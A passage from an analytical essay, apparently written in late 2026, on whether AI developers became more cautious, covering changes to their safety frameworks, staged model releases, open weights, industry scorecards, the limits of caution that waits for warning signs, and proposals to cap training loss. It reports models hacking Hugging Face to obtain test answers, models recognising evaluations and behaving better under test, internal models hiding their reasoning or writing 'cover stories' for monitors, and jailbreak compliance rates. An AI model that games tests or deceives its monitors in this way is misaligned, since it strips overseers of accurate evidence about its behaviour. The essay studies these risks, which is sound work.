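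Longer explanations were not always more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words, about seven times as long as OpenAI's account of its 2025 revision, but Anthropic identified a smaller share of its changes. Companies that listed more separate items tended to identify more of their changes, though eight pairs are too few to be sure.

Companies mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings but were less likely to make clear what a weakening had changed. On the lenient count, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings went unidentified. On the strict count, the figures were 70% and 52%. Zhu does not infer that the companies meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they worked on and overlook individual sentences.

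The study's main weakness is that only Zhu checked the classifications by hand. Claude models did much of the first coding and all the independent checks, even though Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases. Two rounds of re-checking cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, so that figure depends heavily on judgement. The other main results changed little, with the strict rate going from 67% to 64% and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%.

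Zhu left out five Anthropic revisions for which the company had published a marked-up copy showing every edit. The count therefore omits the exclusion of insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Zhu separately checked one marked-up revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, four of them weakenings and one an addition. One of the five affected which internal models a Risk Report must cover, and it is visible only in the marked-up copy. Anthropic published version 3.1 on April 2, 2026, five days before it announced Mythos Preview, which its staff had been using for more than five weeks. The edit may be unrelated to that model, but an outsider would want an explanation.

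California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. The European code of practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both with a general description, and proposes that laws require a list of every material change and its direction. The share of unidentified changes rose from 60% in revisions before 2026 to 67% in later ones, so the new duty has not yet visibly helped.

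### Why promises loosened while some precautions grew

Zhu's study covers what companies wrote, but some companies became more careful in practice while their written promises became weaker. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but it withheld Mythos Preview in April, and its biological safeguards improved over the same period.

Part of the explanation is that the stronger precautions cover current models, while the weakened promises concern future ones. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it had already built and paid for. It gave up commitments to future protections, such as security against state hackers, that would have cost far more.

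Companies may also have learned that their early rules were badly designed. Anthropic found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. But learning should often lead to more precise rules, and Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds when they revised them. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerously fast AI progress, but now refers only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Google said at the time that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had set a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test, but replaced it with a general promise to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

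SB 53 gives companies another reason to promise less, because a developer that breaks its published framework can be accused of breaking the law, as OpenAI was over GPT-5.3-Codex. This legal risk probably matters now, but it did not start the trend toward weaker commitments. In revisions published before SB 53 took effect, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in revisions published afterwards.

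The simplest explanation may be that leaders want to be careful without being bound by written commitments. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though its policy did not require it to, which fits this explanation well.

Sutskever predicted that companies would behave more cautiously, which they can do without promising anything, so weaker promises don't refute him. But Anthropic wrote that it was changing its policy "before we reach these higher levels", so it removed the most demanding requirements before they could constrain it. That counts against the idea that developers accept larger sacrifices as their models become more powerful. OpenAI is a partial counterexample. Its 2025 revision kept a rule that it would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The rule became relevant 16 months later, and OpenAI held back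 much of its work on Astra.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it needed to go beyond its current framework and promised to revise it to cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023.

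OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December. Zhu's collection, which includes documents up to July 2026, contains only the 2023 and 2025 versions. In a May 2026 compliance document, also in the collection, OpenAI said it would continue to use and develop the framework. The company's November post on managing frontier risk describes its current safeguards but does not replace the framework.

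The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Instead, it placed Astra at that level and released the model under the existing framework. OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had only stated an expectation. It is harder to tell whether the company met the rule about halting development. OpenAI announced stricter security and monitoring requirements in August, before it restarted its large training run, and it could reasonably argue that these were the standards the rule called for. But the framework still doesn't define a Critical standard that anyone outside the company could check them against.

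OpenAI has so far published some of its strictest rules, such as the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, only in blog posts. It could make these rules lasting commitments by including them in its new framework, or it could leave them out.

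## Did caution spread beyond the most careful companies?

Most examples of new caution in 2025 and 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Sutskever predicted that all AI companies would become more careful. The other companies also matter because criminals can choose which model to use, so one careless developer can undo much of what the careful ones achieve.

### Google's quick succession of models

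Google took a similar approach about five months after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to defenders. On September 3, 2026, it opened the Fairwind Program, which gives security teams early access to its models, and on September 30 it offered its new Gemini 4 Argon only to members. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that more than 650 organisations had joined by then and that they received a version without the filters against hacking. Google said it was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

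According to *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026), members must go through a background check, and only their internal security teams may use the model. They must log its use and may not share their access. But Fairwind gave an unfiltered model to roughly 13 times as many organisations as Project Glasswing did at its start, which helps more defenders but also gives thieves and careless employees more opportunities.

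Argon reached paying users on October 13. Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, 15 days later, and again started with selected defenders. It promised a broad release "as soon as possible" once it had gathered feedback and improved its filters (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

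Both models spent exactly 13 days in limited release, compared with the 63 days between Mythos Preview and its public successor. The identical periods look more like a planned stage of a product launch than waits for good enough safeguards, which would have taken the same time only by coincidence, though two cases are too few to be sure. Google may also have needed less time than Anthropic because it could reuse Argon's safeguards for Carbon.

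On November 18, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes as the company's "fourth model in just seven weeks". Neon scored only one point more than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' general test of ability, whereas Carbon had scored nine points more than Argon on an earlier comparison. Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, presented Google's speed as an achievement, saying that Carbon "illustrates the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward" (quoted in Constantin, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, 2026).

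Google also reported that Carbon behaved better than Argon. Serious warnings about misbehaviour in Google's internal programming environments fell by almost 80%, and Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims. Google had not published a technical report when it announced these results, so readers could not examine them. Independent testers, whose results readers could examine, found that Carbon invented answers more often than Argon on a test of factual knowledge. Both this result and Google's could be right, because the tests may measure different things.

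Google's disclosure did improve in another respect. Its overdue 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not include results from attempts to provoke dangerous answers. An expert told Fortune that this suggested Google had not finished its safety tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has sections on outside testing, resistance to jailbreaks, loss of control, and whether the model deliberately underperforms when it notices a test. It concludes that Argon automates some parts of AI research but does not significantly speed up the research as a whole.

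Laws may explain this change better than fear does. California and the European Union had introduced reporting duties since the Gemini 2.5 release, and the report's title closely resembles the name of a document that the EU's code of practice requires. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. Google became more careful about who gets a model first and more open about its tests, but its release dates show no sign of a slowdown.

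### Meta's move towards closed models

Meta was once the most prominent American advocate of publishing model weights. In February 2023, it offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone put a copy online within about a week. That July, Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models were safer because many people could examine them and no single company would control them. He also pointed out that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away.

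In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without publishing the weights. Taken at face value, this matches Sutskever's prediction, because Meta expected its models to become more powerful and stopped giving everyone a permanent copy.

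But the commercial reasons for openness had also weakened. Meta had spent heavily on researchers and data centres, and publishing weights let competitors benefit from that spending. Meta also postponed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in 2025 because of doubts about its performance rather than its safety.

Better testing would be stronger evidence of caution than secrecy, which also serves Meta's business, but Meta published little about its tests in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' disclosures about tests of their models' hacking ability. Meta's Llama documentation contained minimal detail and no numerical results, while another developer listed its exercises, gave scores and related them to the thresholds in its safety framework. Meta later added more commitments to its framework than any other company in Zhu's study,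 which is encouraging but shows only what Meta promised.

### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, calling it the most intelligent model in the world, but published no system card with it. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. They had an interest in criticising a competitor, but their own employers published system cards. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not check this claim until August 20, six weeks after the launch.

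The model card that xAI published that day described filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. It also gave results for a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. Grok 4 did so 43% of the time. In its safety framework, published the same day, xAI promised to keep this rate below 50%, which was a loose limit. Grok 4.1 reached 49% in November, and xAI later dropped the numerical limit.

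When a model's score leaves it almost no room to get worse, the company should work on the model. xAI may have had good technical reasons to drop a single crude test, but doing so removed the only part of the rule that outsiders could easily check.

In January 2026, xAI quickly restricted Grok's image editing after a public outcry and action by several governments. Users had been asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Image tools had been able to produce such pictures for years, so a capability jump does not explain the timing.

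### Weights that nobody can recall

DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, let anyone download the weights of their leading models. Amazon and the French company Mistral also publish the weights of some of their models. With the weights, researchers can examine a model closely, and a hospital or security firm can run it without sending private data to anyone else.

A developer that deletes its own copy of a model's weights does not affect the copies people have already downloaded. Mistral distributed its first model in September 2023 through BitTorrent, which lets users copy files directly from one another, so there was no central server to switch off. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026 and later restored it with a stricter filter, but a developer cannot do either with a model whose weights it has published.

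The safeguards are also much easier to remove. Someone who runs the model outside the developer's service avoids the developer's filters, and can weaken the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it on a few examples of it complying. If researchers find a new danger after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but attackers have no reason to switch to it.

Ordinary safety tests are therefore less useful for open models. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it reported how well the model resisted various attempts to get harmful answers. Those results apply to the model as published, so they don't measure what it could do after an attacker had trained the refusals away.

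DeepSeek's refusals were weak even without such training. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre serves a government that competes with China, so its choice of comparison may not have been neutral. But the gap is large, and anyone can repeat the test on DeepSeek's model because its weights are public.

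The best example of a developer delaying an open model over safety is OpenAI, which mostly sells closed models. In July 2025, it postponed its gpt-oss models to run more safety tests. Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI's researchers then trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI released the models on August 5, less than a month after announcing the delay.

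This was the right kind of test, since it imitated what an attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI had been skipping this kind of fine-tuning test. But attackers will have years to find better methods than OpenAI used. A cautious developer would therefore need a larger safety margin for an open model than for a closed one. Competition among open developers discourages this, because users can quickly switch to a better free model.

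### Scores across the industry

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

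These figures are low partly because the standard is high. AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades. Their scores are better compared with 54%, which a company would earn by adopting, on every criterion, the best practice already in use at any of the 12. The gap is widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, although auditing hardly depends on new AI research.

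This suggests that good practices spread slowly even when a competitor has published them. But Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, so their scores are too low for companies that take precautions without promising them and too high for companies that break their promises. They also mainly checked whether a commitment exists, which takes less judgement than rating its quality but is less informative about safety.

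The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies on their frameworks, testing, safety research, governance and other practices. The table gives the overall grades from the first three editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
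| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |

Every company did better in the last of these editions than in the first one that included it, which is some evidence that practice improved across the industry. But most of the lower-graded companies stayed well below the leaders. The institute also changed its indicators and panel between editions, so a small rise may come from the change in grading. Companies that answer its questionnaire also give the experts more to credit. All three editions came out before Mythos Preview, so they can't show how companies reacted to the jumps of 2026.

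By contrast, average scores fell from 58 to 40 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports. The index, produced by a Stanford-led team, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their training data, computing power, models and users. Axios also reports that Stanford's AI Index found the most capable models to be the least transparent. Researchers had revised the Transparency Index's questions and added secretive companies such as xAI, so the fall doesn't mean that every developer disclosed less.

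The two indices can also both be right. A company may test its models more thoroughly and also stop describing its training data, because that information helps competitors. The transparency index is weaker evidence about Sutskever's prediction, since much of what it covers has little to do with catastrophic risk. It is more relevant to whether outsiders can check the prediction, because they rely partly on what companies disclose.

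### How long the lead lasted

Mythos Preview shows how quickly other companies catch up with a capability that one developer withholds. Comparable models reached ordinary customers on the following dates.

| Model | General release began | Days after Mythos Preview was announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 63 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 149 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | 189 |
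| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10, 2026 | 217 |

OpenAI took at most about five months to match the withheld ability, since Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. It may have done so sooner, as customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach, by early July. The dates for Google are less certain because the companies used different tests. Without its filters, Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, but that score can't be compared with Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview on Firefox.

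Anthropic ended the delay itself, apparently before any competitor sold a comparable model and made further waiting pointless. Competition may still have influenced the decision.

All four models came with filters for ordinary customers. The danger will be greater when anyone can download an equally capable model and run it without filters. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in late 2025 that the gap averaged three months. If the gap for Mythos Preview falls within that range, an open equivalent would appear sometime between July 2026 and April 2027. But the estimates concern general ability, and open models may be further behind at hacking than at mathematics or programming.

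### Time for defenders

A few months can still be useful, because any flaw that defenders fix before criminals get a similar model can no longer be used against updated systems.

A short head start like this helps large technology companies most, because its value depends on how quickly people install fixes. A browser can update itself on most computers within days, so even Google's 13 days could protect many users. A hospital may run the same medical equipment for ten years and be unable to shut it down for an update. Publishing a fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw, which makes users who are slow to update more vulnerable for a while.

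The argument works less well for other dangers. Software makers can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines, but nobody can do that for human vulnerability to a new virus. Better vaccines and detection take years to develop, so delaying the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons by a few months would add little protection unless governments used the time to prepare.

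### From example to custom and law

Leaders can also influence others by showing that a precaution is practical. Within six months of Anthropic's announcement, both OpenAI and Google had limited their strongest hacking features to selected users at first. They may have copied Anthropic, responded to government pressure or reached the same conclusion independently. Whatever the reason, a large developer that gave everyone such features on the first day would now have to explain why it departed from common practice.

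Companies have developed some of these shared practices deliberately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an "emerging industry consensus" among the forum's members on when a model's hacking ability becomes an extreme risk. It was published in February, before Mythos Preview, so the big developers had already begun to agree on the danger. The forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and says they also share information about threats. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

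Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge their risks relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If each company considers itself safe enough when it is no worse than the others, companies can use one competitor's lapse to justify their own.

Laws can require caution from companies that would not copy it voluntarily. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which obliges them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. Mistral signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses is still subject to the act and has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

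California's SB 53 also covers models that developers use only internally. But it holds each company to a framework that the company writes itself, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was taking in revenue at an annual rate of $30 billion, which is about $1 million every 18 minutes. The fine matters less to such a company than the embarrassment of a public finding that it broke its commitments. Neither would do much to deter a developer that has promised little and cares less about its reputation.

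## Can caution that waits for warning signs be relied on?

Reactive caution is precaution that a developer adopts only after a capability or an accident has shown the danger. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is the clearest example. Anyone who relies on such caution to prevent a catastrophe has to accept five premises:

1. Danger shows itself before it causes irreversible harm.
2. Developers can read the signs.
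3. They can build safeguards in the time left.
4. Enough developers respond.
5. Their restraint covers what they do with models internally, as well as what they release.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. These percentages are only illustrative, and the premises are not really independent. A developer that notices the warning signs early also has more time to build safeguards, so the true odds may be better than these figures.

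### Warnings before disasters

Hacking gives developers plenty of early warnings. Models broke into Hugging Face just to get the answers to a test, and OpenAI learned a great deal from the breach, which did limited damage. Hacking will probably keep producing such warnings, because attacks are common and most victims can restore their systems.

Few people try to make biological weapons, so years could pass without an incident, and the first sign that a model had helped someone might be an outbreak. Developers therefore have to rely on tests for warning.

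Misaligned AI is harder to judge. Today's models often misbehave clumsily enough for developers to notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But Shah concedes that a more capable AI might behave well until it had enough power to succeed. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", though no such models exist yet. If this prediction is right, warnings will become rarer as the danger grows, and a year without incidents could mean either that the models are safe or that they are good at hiding misbehaviour.

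### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic expected to know when a model crossed one of its capability thresholds. Instead, models came close to a threshold and the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as an example.

Quick tests of biological knowledge were useful while models failed them, because a model that cannot answer the questions probably cannot guide a novice through making a weapon. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of these tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It also lacked a convincing argument that the risk was high, because a model may know the theory and still be of little help to someone doing the lab work.

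Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the trial was slow and did not settle the question. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 only 63 days after Mythos Preview, so a three-month trial of Mythos Preview would have ended after the model already had a successor.

Anthropic could still protect its own models without proof of danger, as it did with Claude Opus 4, but it had only "a weak external case" for asking others to act. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to pause together when tests reveal a dangerous capability, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That agreement has little practical effect if nobody can tell when capabilities are that dangerous. Open Philanthropy warned that if-then commitments rely on accurate tests, and that testing was not on track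 to play the role people expected.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Running more tests of the same kind will make the developer more confident in that figure without correcting it.

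Recent models seem to recognise tests more often. Bengio and colleagues found this across the industry, and OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of this than its predecessor. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. But some of Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

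*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further increases in evaluation and training awareness". This is a forecast, not a measurement, although Pachocki can see models that outsiders cannot. In the same passage, he expects new transformative abilities and admits that "we may not be testing for them today". A developer can therefore miss a warning sign because it didn't test for it, as well as because the sign is ambiguous or the model hides it.

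### The time left

Anthropic published its list of planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024 and activated the standard seven months later. Whether seven months is fast enough depends on how much models improve in that time.

One measure of progress is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026, it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Over seven months of preparation, loss would fall by 0.013 at the old rate and 0.091 at the new one.

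A drop in loss is not a direct measure of danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI had tested the models on only a small amount of text. The curve also cannot show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research.

Developers have given more direct evidence of AI's contribution. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote most of its code. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written for OpenAI, said that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, but that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also from METR, concluded that the abilities that matter for AI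 research were becoming harder to measure as well. Developers may therefore have less time to respond and take longer to realise that they need to.

AI can speed up safety research as well as capabilities research, and OpenAI wants its automated researchers to do both. If both accelerated equally, developers might be no worse off. But many precautions depend on steps that AI does not speed up much. Laboratory trials need people at benches, companies have to hire and vet security staff, hospitals have to install updates, and legislatures have to pass laws.

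Developers do not yet know what safeguard to build against the most serious danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

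On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI development.

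Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories. They include Amodei, Kaplan, Clark and Leike from Anthropic; Pachocki and Jain from OpenAI; Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. In an early count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, and senior researchers signed at higher rates. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was largely missing from the list.

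The signatories wanted a pause to be possible but did not ask for one yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". A company that slows down needs a way to check that its rivals, including those in other countries, have done the same. Developers and governments would have to invent the checks, negotiate who carries them out and give inspectors access, which they could hardly do in the weeks after an alarming discovery. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought that having no plan for one "would be negligent".

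Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was too soft. Its phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to models that sometimes break out of test environments or to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz defended the ambiguity as necessary to get so many signatures. That is probably true, but the vague wording also makes it unclear which warning sign should trigger a slowdown. A government could build everything requested in the letter and then find that the companies disagree about when to use it.

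The US government's position is another obstacle. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause," because China would not. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to slow down, less careful developers could continue.

The letter shows that many of the people closest to the technology already see it as powerful, as Sutskever predicted. But they did not expect their fear alone to slow their employers down.

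### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, Mills's sources described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that were far more powerful than anything on sale. Rapid progress in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research had made these models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others doubted it and wanted the companies to stop training new models.

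*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that employees are debating whether the companies should use future frontier models only internally, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but someone could still steal it, and it could still escape or help design a more dangerous successor. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Companies will also want to use their unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

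Narrower products would let people benefit from a powerful model without unrestricted access to it, as Project Glasswing did for security work, but the full model would still run inside the company. Stopping training would keep that company from building even more dangerous models, but it would require the biggest sacrifice and would not make existing models safer.

Employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and none of Mills's sources gave their names. But Mills had more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the problem in its reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

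Both companies have begun to restrict internal use. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment test before more of its staff could use it. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests, but OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its models had broken out, so a slightly better-hidden problem could go unnoticed for more than 14 days.

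### What can be said for waiting

People who take precautions before they have evidence can choose the wrong ones. OpenAI misjudged how people would misuse GPT-2, and researchers came to oppose the early advice to train models on writing about AI safety. Precautions against dangers that do not appear also make later warnings less credible.

OpenAI's pause was effective partly because the breach had shown the company which services were vulnerable and which work nobody was monitoring. If OpenAI had paused in 2023, it would have had time to make fixes, but without a similar list of problems to fix.

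In November 2026, by contrast, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay and that "we undertook it proactively". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work such as alignment. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

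Anthropic's delay of the training run is some evidence that a developer can slow down before an accident forces it to, even after dropping its written promise to pause. But Anthropic already had evidence to act on, since it had disclosed incidents with earlier models that summer and its employees were worried about its existing models. The delay also came less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety called the company unsafe, so criticism may have contributed. Outsiders cannot check when the training run would otherwise have started, but reassigning 100 engineers is a real sacrifice if Anthropic follows through.

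The argument for waiting is much stronger as a guide to which precautions to choose than as a reason not to prepare. A developer that does not know what its next model will be able to do can still monitor its agents, isolate its research systems and agree with rivals on how to verify a slowdown. OpenAI would have benefited from monitoring and isolation whatever danger had appeared first.

### A shared limit on training

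Companies that want to slow down together need a measurement they can all track. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which is closely related to loss. To calculate it, a developer shows a pretrained model some text it has not seen before. At each step, the developer records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens, loss is

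L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41%. Pachocki expects transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50%. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

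Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards, in reinforcement learning. The table uses figures reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) to compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on an Anthropic index that combines many tests of ability.

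| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a developer could change its training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that change, but they might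 miss a subtler one.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

He would therefore track three things besides loss: a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measurements would cover internal models and might reveal some dangers before release. But a model that recognises when it is being tested could distort the first two, so better measurement alone will not solve the problem of how to interpret warning signs.

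A limit on loss might still help. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open models with the same loss improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. Ivanov was not sure this held for closed models, but if it did, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues thought even the simple version would be worth having if a reasonable third party enforced it.

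### Alternatives to relying on reactive caution

Four alternatives would each repair some of the five premises.

| Alternative | What it would repair | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Binding thresholds, which the law enforces | Companies that see a danger and do not respond, including in internal use if the law covers it | Tests may not show whether a model has crossed the threshold |
| Safety margins, which require precautions well before a model becomes dangerous | Ambiguous signs and too little time | A capability jump can skip the margin, and companies may narrow it to save money |
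| Outside approval of training, internal use or release | Companies that judge their own models too kindly | Outsiders depend on the company's access and face the same ambiguous tests |
| Verified agreements between companies or countries | Rivals that continue while others slow down | Some may cheat or refuse to join |

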